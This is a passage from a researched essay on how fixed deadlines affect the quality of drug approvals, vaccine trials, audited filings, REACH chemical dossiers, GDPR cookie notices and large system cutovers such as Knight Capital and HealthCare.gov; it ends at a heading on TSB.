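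An independent team reached a different answer for almost the same years. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Healio (2017) reports that 23.6% were approved near the deadline and that 32% of all the products later had a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a safety communication. Products approved near the deadline had such events at 1.9 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1). The two teams' results can both be right, because Downing's team counted safety communications and included biologics, while the FDA team did neither.

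Downing and colleagues also found that products the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had about half the usual rate of safety events. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, published in February 2026, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues found that among recent drugs, those reviewed for more than 400 days reached their first safety action in about one-sixth of the time. This is probably because difficult drugs take longer to review and cause more safety problems afterward. The total length of a review is a poor measure of haste, so studies that compare approvals on either side of a deadline are more useful.

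Europe's results are less clear. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has 210 days to assess a standard application. *Regulatory review time and post-market safety events for novel medicines* (Zeitoun, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2015) examined 161 medicines, 26 of which were approved in the 30 days before that limit. Safety problems followed for 38.5% of the 26 and 28.7% of the rest. The difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio about 1.5, confidence interval roughly 0.6 to 3.7). The European data are therefore consistent with no effect, but also with an effect as large as the one Downing found.

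The EMA's deadline also puts less pressure on its staff, because the clock stops while the agency waits for a company to answer questions. An assessor who is worried about a drug near day 200 can gain time by asking another question. The median review in the study took 337 days.

### Deadlines that nobody set

Regulators also speed up approvals before dates that carry no penalty. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 approvals from the United States and 4,871 from the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980.

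| | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approvals in December | 15.1% | 21.1% |
| Average share in each other month | 7.7% | 7.2% |
| Extra approvals in the last ten days of a month | 46% | 51% |

These regulators work to different time limits, so their formal deadlines would not all fall in December. Cohen, Gurun and Li found no calendar-year quota at any of the agencies. The FDA reports its output by a fiscal year that ends in September, so a quota there should have produced a surge that month. The researchers think the December surge happens because people like to finish pending work before a natural break.

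Holidays provided a way to check this. US approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, but approvals elsewhere did not. In the week before Lunar New Year, approvals rose in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the United States or Europe. The figures for other countries need some caution because they use the date a commercial database first listed a drug as registered or launched, and some of those dates may reflect a company's sales plans. The US dates came from the FDA.

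The researchers then counted reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year, in both the United States and Europe, though the US estimate was borderline significant. Drugs approved at the end of a month had about 24% more reports in the United States and 8% more in Europe.

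Perhaps regulators simply leave their worst drugs until December. Cohen and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They adjusted for the disease, the size of the market and priority status, and the difference remained.
- They checked whether December drugs were more novel, either in their chemistry or in the part of the body's machinery they acted on. They were not.
- They calculated when each US drug would have been due if the FDA had taken exactly its allotted time. Companies hoping for a lenient December review would submit standard applications in February and priority ones in June. Applications did not bunch in those months, and drugs due in December had no more reports than others.

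In the last and most persuasive test, drugs that the FDA approved in December were worse than others, but drugs that were due in December were not. Still, regulators may know things about a drug that none of these measures capture, such as a doubt about one trial. A reviewer who puts off a doubtful case all year and then approves it in December would produce the same pattern without rushing.

In years when December's share of approvals was nine percentage points higher, drugs approved that month had about 10% more reports each. One would expect this if reviewers had less time for each drug.

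Other results in the paper are harder to explain. US drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving had about 2.4 times as many reports as others, which is a suspiciously large effect for a few days' haste and is based on a small number of drugs. American reviewers had no reason to hurry before Lunar New Year, and US drugs approved in the week before it showed no difference in the total number of reports. But they had about 67% more reports of deaths, a statistically significant increase and a larger one than the 24% for December. Something other than haste can evidently produce differences of this size.

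The analysis also counts a drug once for every disease it treats, so one troublesome drug can be counted many times. The researchers accounted for similarities among drugs for the same disease but not for these repeated counts, which probably makes their results look more certain than they are.

Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. They reached the lower figure by multiplying 77 December approvals a year by 1,200 reports of suspected harm per drug, a 20% increase in reports, and the 7.6% of reports that involve a death. But a report doesn't establish that the drug caused the harm, and many of the patients were already seriously ill. The estimate also leaves out people who benefited from getting a drug sooner. The researchers acknowledged that if regulators are generally too cautious, a looser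 review could do more good than harm. That would still not be a reason to loosen review only in the last weeks of the year.

The surge is well established, and the difference in safety is plausible but less certain. One of the paper's proposals is for regulators to hold approvals made just before a holiday and look at them again in January, which would have little downside whether or not the difference is real.

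### The Covid-19 vaccines

In 2020 governments and drug companies ran one of the largest crash programs in medical history. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January. The FDA authorized a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on December 11 and one from Moderna a week later. The mumps vaccine, previously the fastest developed, had taken about four years.

Much of the time saved in 2020 came from preparing each trial phase while the previous one was still running. A company usually tests a vaccine on a few dozen people, studies the results, raises money, tests it on several hundred, and only then plans a trial with thousands. Each pause protects the company from spending money on a vaccine that fails. In 2020 the companies still used the early results. Pfizer and BioNTech tested two main candidates on small groups and chose the one with milder side effects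 days before the large trial began in July.

Manufacturers also made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The US government paid for much of Moderna's early production. Pfizer bore the risk itself but had a $1.95 billion order that depended on its vaccine succeeding. Had the trials failed, the companies would have thrown the doses away, but the program accepted this large financial risk to avoid taking risks with the tests.

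The large Covid-19 vaccine trials kept their usual form. Pfizer's had about 44,000 participants and Moderna's about 30,000, and half of the participants in each trial received a placebo. E1, the international guideline for medicines that people take for years, recommends about 1,500 people in total. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) used it as the benchmark for medicines approved in Europe between 2011 and 2023. Vaccines need larger trials because healthy people take them, but the Covid-19 trials were large even for vaccines.

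The Covid-19 vaccine trials finished quickly partly because so many people were catching the disease. Pfizer planned its final analysis for when 164 participants had fallen ill with Covid-19. By mid-November, 170 had fallen ill, of whom 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have needed about ten times as long to collect that evidence, regardless of how much money or overtime went into it.

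Time pressure could easily have shortened the safety follow-up. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on November 3. In October the FDA published a requirement that trials follow half of their participants for at least two months after the last dose. It reasoned that harmful reactions to vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. The rule made authorization before the election practically impossible, and Trump called it a "political hit job." Pfizer applied on November 20, after meeting the requirement.

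The FDA then took three weeks to complete a review that normally takes months. It still held a public meeting of its advisory committee, a step that Carpenter and colleagues suspected its deadlines left too little time for. It authorized Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use in December 2020 but waited for a longer follow-up before granting full approval in August 2021.

The program missed its output targets instead. US officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but about three million had received a dose by then. British Airways made the opposite choice at Terminal 5, keeping the opening date and shortening the testing.

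Some of the hurried work went wrong. A Baltimore factory making two vaccines contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's with an ingredient from AstraZeneca's, ruining up to 15 million doses. Quality checks caught the mistake before anyone received the doses. The plant's operator had a record of problems with training and cleanliness, so haste was probably not the only cause.

A two-month follow-up was also too short to show how long protection would last. In Pfizer's later data, the vaccine's efficacy fell from 96% in the first two months after the second dose to 84% after four months. But waiting to measure that decline would have led to many more deaths, because about 3,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid-19 in January 2021.

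### Harms too rare for the trials

In the spring of 2021 doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men who had recently received a Pfizer or Moderna vaccine. Most recovered quickly. Neither trial had identified the risk, and some people concluded that the companies had tested too fast.

The detection formula from the first section helps to check this, with *p* as the share of vaccinated people who are harmed and *n* as the number of people vaccinated in the trial. By August 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had confirmed 1,626 cases among about 192 million vaccinated people, or one in 118,000. About 22,000 people received the vaccine in Pfizer's trial and 15,000 in Moderna's:

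| Vaccinated people | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|
| 22,000 (Pfizer) | 17% |
| 37,000 (both trials) | 27% |
| 354,000 | 95% |

For a 95% chance of at least one myocarditis case in the vaccine group, a trial would have needed about 700,000 people, half of them given a placebo. Even then, one case would have been weak evidence that the vaccine causes myocarditis, because the condition also occurs in unvaccinated people.

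A longer trial of the same size would not have helped, because most cases began within a week of a dose. Pfizer could have followed the same 22,000 people for two years and still had about the same 17% chance of seeing at least one case. The true rate was probably somewhat higher than the reported one, since doctors do not report every case, but even at three times the reported rate the chance would have been only about 43%.

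The risk was much greater for some groups. Among boys aged 16 and 17, about one in 9,400 developed myocarditis after a second Pfizer dose. A trial would have needed about 28,000 vaccinated boys for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and Pfizer's first large trial included very few people of that age. Recruiting more boys, rather than running the trial longer, could have improved the odds.

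The harm became visible within about six months, once millions of people had been vaccinated. For the drugs in Downing's study, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years. Fewer people take an ordinary new drug, so doctors need longer to see enough cases.

Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused a rare kind of blood clot, which US officials recognized in April 2021 after six cases among about 6.8 million doses. At that rate, the company's trial, which vaccinated about 22,000 people, had only a 2% chance of including a case. One participant, a 25-year-old man, did have such a clot, and the company paused the trial in October 2020 to investigate. It found no clear evidence that the vaccine was responsible and resumed the trial less than two weeks later.

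## Compliance paperwork due by a fixed date

Many rules require a company to file a document about its own products or conduct by a fixed date. The company can then carry on with business without waiting for a review, whereas it can't sell a new medicine until the FDA has reviewed it. The regulator may check the document later or not at all, so a company can meet its deadline with a document that looks complete but lacks substance. Defense Department managers did this when they certified untested systems as ready for the year 2000.

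How a deadline affects this paperwork depends partly on how early the work can start. Auditors cannot finish checking a company's yearly accounts until the year is over, but chemical companies and websites had years to prepare for new European rules.

### Audited accounts in fewer days

Companies whose shares trade in the United States file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and an outside auditor has to examine the accounts first. Companies used to have 90 days after the end of their financial year to file. The SEC cut this to 75 days for all but the smaller companies, starting at the end of 2003, and to 60 days for the largest companies, starting three years later.

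The new deadlines forced only some audits to speed up. An audit that had taken 85 days now had to finish at least ten days sooner, while one that already took 60 days could go on as before. In *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017) used this difference to study earnings quality, which is roughly how faithfully a company's reported profit reflects its performance. Earnings quality fell after the SEC shortened the deadlines, but only at companies whose audits finished in fewer days. The drop was worse at the smaller of the companies subject to the new rules, and worse after the first cut than after the second.

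This is fairly good evidence that the lost time did the damage, because a recession or a new accounting standard should also have lowered earnings quality at companies with unhurried audits. Still, the companies that had to speed up were the slow ones, which may have had more complicated accounts or weaker finance departments. The researchers also inferred audit quality from reported profits rather than inspecting the auditors' work. They did survey 32 retired audit partners, whose answers pointed to difficulty getting complex valuations in time and evaluating them properly.

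*Accelerated Filing Deadlines, Internal Controls, and Financial Statement Quality* found that misstatements were more likely to begin in the period just after filing deadlines shortened. It dates errors by when they began because a harmful rule should produce new errors soon after it takes effect, even though an error can sit in a company's books for years before anyone corrects it.

Smaller companies kept their old deadline, but *Unexpected Consequences* reports that their audits took longer if their auditor also had many clients with the new, shorter deadlines. These auditors were short of time partly because a separate rule, introduced in the same years, required larger companies and their auditors to start testing internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. It is therefore hard to say how much of the harm came from the shorter deadlines alone.

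Doyle and Magilke (2013) found less harm, at least among big companies. In *Decision Usefulness and Accelerated Filing Deadlines*, they measured how strongly the stock market reacted when a 10-K came out. The SEC had argued that earlier reports would be more useful to investors, while opponents expected them to be less accurate. The reaction weakened significantly for smaller firms whose deadline went from 90 to 75 days, but did not change significantly for larger ones. A weaker reaction suggests that investors learned less from the report, though not necessarily that it contained more errors. Larger firms may have coped better because they have more staff to put on the job.

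Few companies responded by filing late. Impink, Lubberink and colleagues (2011), in *Did accelerated filing requirements and SOX Section 404 affect the timeliness*, found no link between the tighter deadlines and late filing, although companies with weak internal controls were late more often. If companies met the new deadlines, they had to make up the time in other ways, such as working overtime, paying higher fees or filing lower-quality reports. The SEC also shortened the deadline for the 8-K, a notice that companies file after an important event. Jessica Watkins found that these notices became less detailed at companies likely to struggle with the new limit, according to a summary of the paper by Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business.

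*10-K Speed* found that companies that filed their annual reports faster also forecast their earnings more accurately, and that companies that sped up over time improved their forecasts. This seems to contradict the evidence above, but a company that files early by choice probably has a well-run finance department, which would explain both results. We can therefore infer little from them about a company that has to hurry because the law changed.

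Better oversight can sometimes prevent the harm without adding any time. Many companies announce their profit before the audit is finished, which makes it awkward for the auditor to find a mistake afterward. *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion* reports an experiment in which audit partners and senior managers were less likely to recommend a correction once the company had announced its figures. The effect disappeared when the audit committee, the board members who oversee the audit, took an active part and kept in touch with the auditors. According to the paper, most real committees did not do this. However, the pressure in this experiment came from the client's public commitment, and an active committee might help less when an auditor runs out of time.

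### Chemical files with missing tests

The European Union adopted REACH, its main law on chemical safety, in December 2006. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and submit a dossier on its hazards. For chemicals already on the market, the main deadlines depended on the yearly amount: 2010 for 1,000 tonnes or more, 2013 for 100 to 1,000 tonnes, and May 31, 2018, for smaller quantities. Companies filed nearly 90,000 registrations over the whole period, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?*.

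Each dossier has to cover a list of properties, called endpoints, such as whether the chemical damages genes, harms fetuses or builds up in living things. For each one, the company can submit results from a standard test or argue that the test is unnecessary. A common argument is read-across, using results from a similar chemical. The law encourages this to spare animals, and a company that needs a new animal test must first ask ECHA for permission.

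Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment checked the dossiers for the largest-volume chemicals as they stood in March 2014, more than three years after their deadline. *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015) reports that 58% of 1,814 dossiers failed on at least one endpoint and only one passed on all of them. The other 42% remained undecided, usually because the company had used read-across or claimed an exemption that needed closer study. In many of the failures, the company had tested a different material from the one it registered without explaining why, or had submitted a study that did not refer to an accepted test method.

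The 58% sounds worse than the typical dossier was. The screening covered eight endpoints, and one failure was enough to fail the whole dossier. About 11% of the individual entries failed. If failures were independent, the share of dossiers with at least one would be:

1 − 0.89^8 ≈ 61%

Most failing dossiers were deficient on only one or two endpoints. A missing test can still matter a great deal, since a regulator cannot restrict a chemical for harming fetuses if nobody has tested it for that effect.

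The institute later examined many of the undecided entries more closely and did the same for chemicals in the 100-to-1,000-tonne group. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, compare the results:

| | 1,000 tonnes or more | 100 to 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Registration deadline | 2010 | 2013 |
| Dossiers as they stood in | March 2014 | March 2017 |
| Entries that met the requirements | 34% | 45% |
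| Entries that did not | 33% | 24% |
| Read-across arguments accepted | 52% | 61% |

The companies with the later deadline did better, but the table cannot show how much of the difference came from the extra two and a half years. Oertel and colleagues suggest that ECHA's framework for judging read-across could be another reason. ECHA published it in 2015, after both deadlines, so companies could have used it only to improve dossiers they had already filed, and the 2014 check came too early to catch any such improvements. The requirements also differed. Larger-volume chemicals needed a fetal toxicity study in two species, while the others needed one in a single species, and the share of acceptable entries on that endpoint was 19% for the larger-volume chemicals and 56% for the others. The institute had also changed some of its methods between the two projects.

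ECHA's own checks found similar gaps. In 2013, 566 of the 928 checks it concluded (61%) led to draft requests for more information, according to its *Evaluation report 2013*. The Food Packaging Forum, a Swiss foundation, reports that ECHA had checked 1,952 registrations by the end of 2017 and found important safety information missing "in the vast majority of cases." The foundation also reports that ECHA asked for more information in 211 of 286 checks (74%) in 2018. ECHA concentrated on chemicals it had reason to worry about, so the rise from 61% does not mean that dossiers were getting worse.

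Some gaps had innocent causes. In 2014 the German reviewers found 196 dossiers in which the company had proposed a reproductive toxicity test. In many of these cases, the company was probably still waiting for permission or results. But such delays cannot explain a study done on the wrong material.

The problem remained in June 2026, almost 16 years after the first deadline. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) lists data quality and companies' failure to update their registrations among the difficulties ECHA reported that month.

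### Websites and the privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018, about two years after its adoption. It requires websites to tell visitors what personal data they collect and, when they rely on consent, to make sure it is clear and freely given. In *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018) followed the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 member states, 6,759 in all, from January to October 2018.

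| Measure | January 2018 | After May 25, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with a privacy policy | 79.6% | 84.5% |
| Sites with a cookie notice | 46.1% | 62.1% |

Half of the sites changed their privacy policies in the last month before the deadline, and 15% had not changed theirs since the law's adoption. Of the 1,281 sites that had no policy in January, 931 still had none at the end of May. After the deadline, the share of sites with a policy rose by only 0.9 percentage points between June and the autumn.

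The deadline caused the late rush, but the work was not necessarily hasty. A company could have spent two years preparing a new policy and posted it only when the law took effect. The sites' handling of visitors' data is more revealing. In January they used an average of 3.5 outside tracking services each, and the researchers found no significant change afterward. Only 37 sites had begun to ask for explicit consent before tracking anyone. Meanwhile, the average policy grew from 3,044 words in March to 3,603 in late May.

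Degeling and colleagues counted the trackers and cookies that sites loaded by default, which the law was supposed to reduce. Errors in this automated count would probably make the sites look better than they were. *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) explains that a program that never clicks "accept" misses every tracker that loads only after consent.

Sixteen months after the deadline, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, checked consent notices on popular British websites. They searched the top 10,000 sites for the five most common consent tools, which are ready-made pop-ups that websites obtain from outside suppliers, and could analyze 680 of them. They applied three minimum conditions:

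| Condition | Share of sites that failed |
|---|---|
| Visitors must actively agree, not just keep browsing | 32.5% |
| Rejecting everything must take no more clicks than accepting | at least 87% |
| No optional boxes may be ticked in advance | 56.2% |

Only 80 sites, or 11.8%, met all three. This is an upper limit, because the program could not detect subtler tricks such as a bright "accept" button beside a faint "reject" one. The figure covers only sites that used these five tools, but hand inspections of other sites found no better results. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites one in which 297 of 300 news sites used designs that steered or tricked visitors into consenting.

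Of the 80 sites that passed, 73 used the same supplier, Quantcast. Only seven of the 401 sites using the other four suppliers passed. All the sites had the same advance notice, so the difference must come from something else, most likely the product. No site using Quantcast's tool treated continued browsing as consent, and fewer of them ticked boxes in advance. Even so, about three-quarters of Quantcast's sites failed.

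Websites also had a reason not to comply. Nouwens and colleagues gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that showed them different consent notices as they browsed. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. The participants were mostly young and well educated, so the exact figure may not hold for everyone, but even half that increase would matter to a site that sells targeted advertising.

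### More time or more checking

Haste alone does not seem to explain the poor documents, because companies had time to repair them after the rush. The chemical companies had more than three years after their deadline and the websites had 16 months, yet most of the documents that researchers checked still fell short. The websites actually had longer to comply because, as Nouwens and colleagues point out, Europe's highest court ruled in 2019 that the consent requirements had been part of EU law since before the GDPR. They also cite a study of an earlier cookie law, in which the share of sites breaking the rules stayed constant for four years.

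Weak checking explains this persistence better. ECHA originally had to check only 5% of registrations. Suppose a company leaves out a test that costs *C*, and ECHA checks its dossier with probability *q*. If the agency finds the gap, the company has to pay for the test after all, plus a fine *F*. The expected cost of leaving the test out is *q*(*C* + *F*), so doing the test on time is cheaper only if:

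*F* > *C*(1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

With a 5% chance of a check, the fine would have to be more than 19 times the cost of the test to deter a company from skipping it, and with a 20% chance, more than four times. The formula does not include the length of notice, but a rushed company might pay a laboratory extra, which would raise *C* and make skipping the test more attractive.

A company could often avoid a fine by supplying the missing data when asked. *REACH Data on Chemicals Needs to be Improved*, an article by the compliance consultancy CIRS Group, reports that a large majority did so once ECHA issued a decision. That is good evidence that many companies could have complied earlier. Waiting also cost them little, since even a company certain it would be checked could put off the expense for years.

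The EU raised the target for checking registrations to 20% in 2019, and ECHA had checked 21% of full registrations by the end of 2023, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. ECHA's latest five-year review found that dossiers had improved, according to EU Transition Pathways, an official EU website. A new registration deadline can't explain the improvement, because none came with the higher target. More frequent checks may explain only part of it, since companies also had clearer guidance and more experience by then.

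European privacy regulators could impose powerful penalties but were slow to use them. Nouwens and colleagues wrote that enforcement was "sorely lacking" and urged regulators to scan websites automatically and to hold the suppliers of consent tools responsible. Regulators eventually acted against some large companies. *Cookiescanner* (2023) mentions a €150 million fine for Google, whose notice hid the option to reject cookies behind another button.

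Haste may still have caused some of these defects. Weak enforcement can then let them persist, because a company that files a poor dossier in a rush has little reason to reopen it if nobody complains. Weak enforcement may also cause the haste, since a company that expects no inspection has less reason to start early. Some companies were probably confused. Springer and colleagues suspected that many had misunderstood the complicated rules on genetic toxicity, where 28% of entries failed. Clearer instructions would have helped those companies more than a later deadline or a larger fine.

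The annual reports are the main evidence that weak enforcement does not fully explain poor quality. Outside auditors examine every set of accounts, so annual reports get far more checking than chemical dossiers or cookie notices, yet quality still fell where auditors had less time than before. More notice would not have helped much, because auditors have the same short period every year and much of the work cannot begin earlier.

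People who check other documents also run short of time. The German institute's first screening of 1,932 chemical dossiers took five months, according to slides that ECHA (2015) presented to companies. The reviewers got through so many by using standard questions and setting aside anything that needed a closer look, so they could not decide on 42% of the dossiers they evaluated.

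## Systems switched on by a fixed date

Faults in a new computer system tend to appear within hours once everybody has to use it, whereas a chemical company can file a poor dossier and hear nothing about it for years. Engineers use the term "cutover" for the moment when a new system or rule replaces the old one for everybody. Of four large cutovers between 2012 and 2018, three went badly enough for officials to investigate, and the investigators disagreed about how much the date mattered.

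### A missed server at Knight Capital

The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new program for small investors' orders on August 1, 2012. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US shares, wanted its customers to be able to take part. The SEC approved the program on July 3, and Knight began installing its code for it on Friday, July 27, five days before the opening.

The code went into a router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that the router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop once it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. The change left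 a latent defect in Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order had been filled.

The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg when it installed the new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work.

Suppose a customer wanted 1,000 shares and Knight's router bought them 100 at a time. Seven of the servers would stop after ten orders, but the eighth would keep sending orders until someone shut it down. On August 1, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and produced about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, an average of nearly 19,000 per order. Knight lost more than $460 million.

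Knight had a chance to prevent this before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at 8:01 that morning, its computers sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled," but staff did not usually read these messages and nobody acted on them. Once the trading went wrong, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made the problem worse because it activated Power Peg on those servers too.

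The SEC's order does not blame the schedule. It says that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the losses, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. Knight had seven years to do the retest. The second check would have taken minutes, and so would a useful test. If the router spread orders evenly over its servers, each flagged test order had a one-in-eight chance of reaching the missed one. Twenty test orders would have had a 93% chance of reaching it at least once:

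1 − (7/8)^20 ≈ 0.93

Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, which is normally a good precaution, but this could not help if nobody sent an order with the flag set until the program opened.

Still, the order is a poor source for judging whether the work was rushed. The SEC was enforcing a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access, and whether the technician was rushed did not affect whether Knight had broken it. Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the rule. A later start might have given Knight time to find the missed server, but only if someone had thought to check.

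An earlier accident suggests that Knight would not have looked. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### HealthCare.gov and the untested whole

The Affordable Care Act, which became law in March 2010, called for every state to have a marketplace where people could compare and buy health insurance. The federal government had to run one for any state that did not build its own, and 36 states used the federal marketplace. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, was responsible for the federal marketplace's website, HealthCare.gov.

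The government planned to open HealthCare.gov on October 1, 2013. The Affordable Care Act required only that insurance coverage begin by January 1, 2014, though some staff and contractors believed it required the October date. The Office of Inspector General (2017) at the Department of Health and Human Services interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors for a case study of the project. It found no sign that anyone at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services had seriously discussed a delay. The White House had publicly committed to the date, and some officials feared that missing it would help opponents in Congress repeal the law.

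CMS had three and a half years but used much of that time to settle policy. It didn't learn how many states the site would serve until around January 2013, and in June it was still deciding whether to use a single application for Medicaid. The main contractor, CGI Federal, built the software in short cycles, often two weeks long. This method lets developers start before they know all the requirements, but it also made late changes easy to request. CGI Federal's managers complained that CMS often changed the requirements mid-cycle.

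In May, CMS asked for a simple system that would let people create accounts early, starting on July 1. The first clear sign of trouble came a week after that date, when the system was still not ready and CMS staff had found 105 defects in it. CMS then added 60 people to the 51 already working on the marketplace, but with two months left, some of those involved thought it was too late for newcomers to learn the work.

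CMS also postponed several features, including the Spanish-language site and a tool for comparing insurance plans, but the parts still arrived too late for a complete end-to-end test. "You can't test what is not built," one contractor told the investigators. A CMS official described the launch as a test, after which the agency would fix whatever failed.

The security tests were unfinished too. A federal agency may not switch on a system until a senior official signs an authorization accepting the risks. On September 24 the head of information security at CMS warned that the main part of the marketplace did not reasonably meet the agency's requirements. Three days later, the CMS administrator signed a six-month authorization on the condition that staff complete the tests and monitor the system. CMS did more security testing in December and issued a full one-year authorization in March 2014.

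This was more honest than the untested Year 2000 certifications because the administrator recorded that work remained, but signing did not make the system any safer on October 1.

On September 26 a limited performance test showed that the site could handle far fewer simultaneous users than planned. CMS asked its computing supplier to double capacity within 72 hours. The supplier rented planes to fetch equipment meant for other customers, and by September 30 a CMS official had reported that capacity was no longer a critical problem.

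Doubling the equipment did little to address the underlying faults, which CMS found after the launch. Some operations made more than 100 database requests when they needed only one or two, and the records in those requests were about ten times as large as they should have been. Together, these faults meant that a single operation could move at least 500 times as much data as necessary.

On October 1 about 250,000 people tried to use the site at once, five times as many as CMS had expected. It began to fail within two hours, and only six people managed to choose a plan that day. The system for creating accounts was the first bottleneck. Its contractor, QSSI, said it had expected people to be able to browse plans without an account, so it had not known that every visitor would have to go through the system. An end-to-end test with realistic numbers of users would probably have exposed the misunderstanding.

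The HHS Office of Inspector General considered the lack of a clear leader the most critical failing. It also blamed poor management of the main contract, resistance to bad news and a compressed timetable. CMS had enough information, because it had received 18 detailed written warnings between July 2011 and July 2013. Poor management and the compressed timetable are hard to separate as causes, because managers who could not agree on requirements in 2012 left the developers with nine months in 2013 to do all the remaining work.

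CMS and its contractors made HealthCare.gov usable by December 1, and 5.4 million people had chosen a plan by the end of the first enrollment period. If CMS had postponed the launch and made the same repairs in private during October and November, it could have opened the site in time for coverage to start in January, though the schedule would have been tight and people would have had less time to enroll.

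But when CMS repaired the site, outside experts joined the project, staff and contractors began working as one team, and managers cut the task list to the most important items. Without a public failure, CMS might have spent two more months working as before. It had opened the website for Medicare's drug benefit three weeks late, and some staff may have assumed it would postpone this launch too.

CMS again had a fixed opening date for the second enrollment period, in November 2014, but it tested extensively and held back new features that were not ready. The team also had a working site to build on, so the better result does not show how much the extra testing contributed.

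### Medical codes that changed two years late

On October 1, 2015, American doctors and hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, a new set of codes for describing illnesses and treatments on every insurance claim. ICD-9 had about 14,000 codes for diagnoses, and ICD-10 had nearly 70,000. If the switch went wrong, insurers could reject millions of claims and medical practices could run short of money.

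The Department of Health and Human Services first proposed October 2011 as the date for the switch. In January 2009, after objections that this was too soon, it settled on October 1, 2013. It later postponed the switch to October 2014, again because many doctors said they were not ready. In April 2014 Congress passed a law, mainly about doctors' pay, that barred the department from switching before October 2015.

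Each delay cost money. CMS estimated in 2012 that postponing by a year would add 10% to 30%, or roughly $1 billion to more than $6 billion, to what the health industry had already spent or budgeted. Much of this fell on organizations that had prepared on time, because they had to maintain both old and new versions of their software and retrain staff who had learned the new codes too early to use them. Postponing a date can penalize organizations that prepared for it and give others a reason to wait for the next delay.

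The second postponement also bought a good deal of testing. CMS had planned one week of end-to-end tests with a small group of outside organizations in July 2014, but canceled it when Congress moved the date. In 2015 it held three rounds, in which doctors, hospitals and billing companies sent in practice claims and CMS processed them as far as a calculated payment:

| Test round | Organizations taking part | Practice claims | Share accepted |
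|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2015 | 661 | 14,929 | 81% |
| April–May 2015 | 875 | 23,138 | 88% |
| July 2015 | about 1,200 | 29,286 | 87% |

Most of the rejected claims had errors unrelated to the new codes, such as a wrong identification number, and some of those errors came only from how people had set up the tests. The test rounds still let each organization look for its own mistakes before they delayed a payment. HealthCare.gov's developers had no comparable tests with the insurers and visitors who would use the site.

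After the change, CMS compared Medicare claims from October 1 to 27 with earlier figures. Medicare returns a rejected claim to the sender because it is incomplete or invalid, while it processes a denied claim but refuses to pay it.

| Share of Medicare claims | Before the change | October 1–27, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected as incomplete or invalid | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Rejected for an invalid ICD-10 code | 0.17% (estimated from tests) | 0.09% |
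| Rejected for an invalid ICD-9 code | 0.17% (estimated from tests) | 0.11% |
| Denied | 10.0% | 10.1% |

Medicare was receiving about 4.6 million claims a day and rejecting roughly 9,000 of them because of invalid codes. These rejections inconvenienced the senders but were nothing like the feared collapse.

These figures make the change look a little better than it was. CMS had agreed with the American Medical Association that for a year it would not deny doctors' claims merely because a code was too vague, provided the code came from the right family. The main worry was that payments would stop, and the denial rate shows that they continued, but it is weak evidence of whether doctors used the new codes accurately. It also covers only Medicare claims from the first four weeks.

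The figures also cannot show that the postponements were necessary, because nobody knows how many claims Medicare would have rejected in October 2013 or 2014. The testing may have mattered more than the extra year, and CMS could perhaps have fitted three rounds of it into the original schedule if it had planned them sooner.

### TSB plans backward from a date

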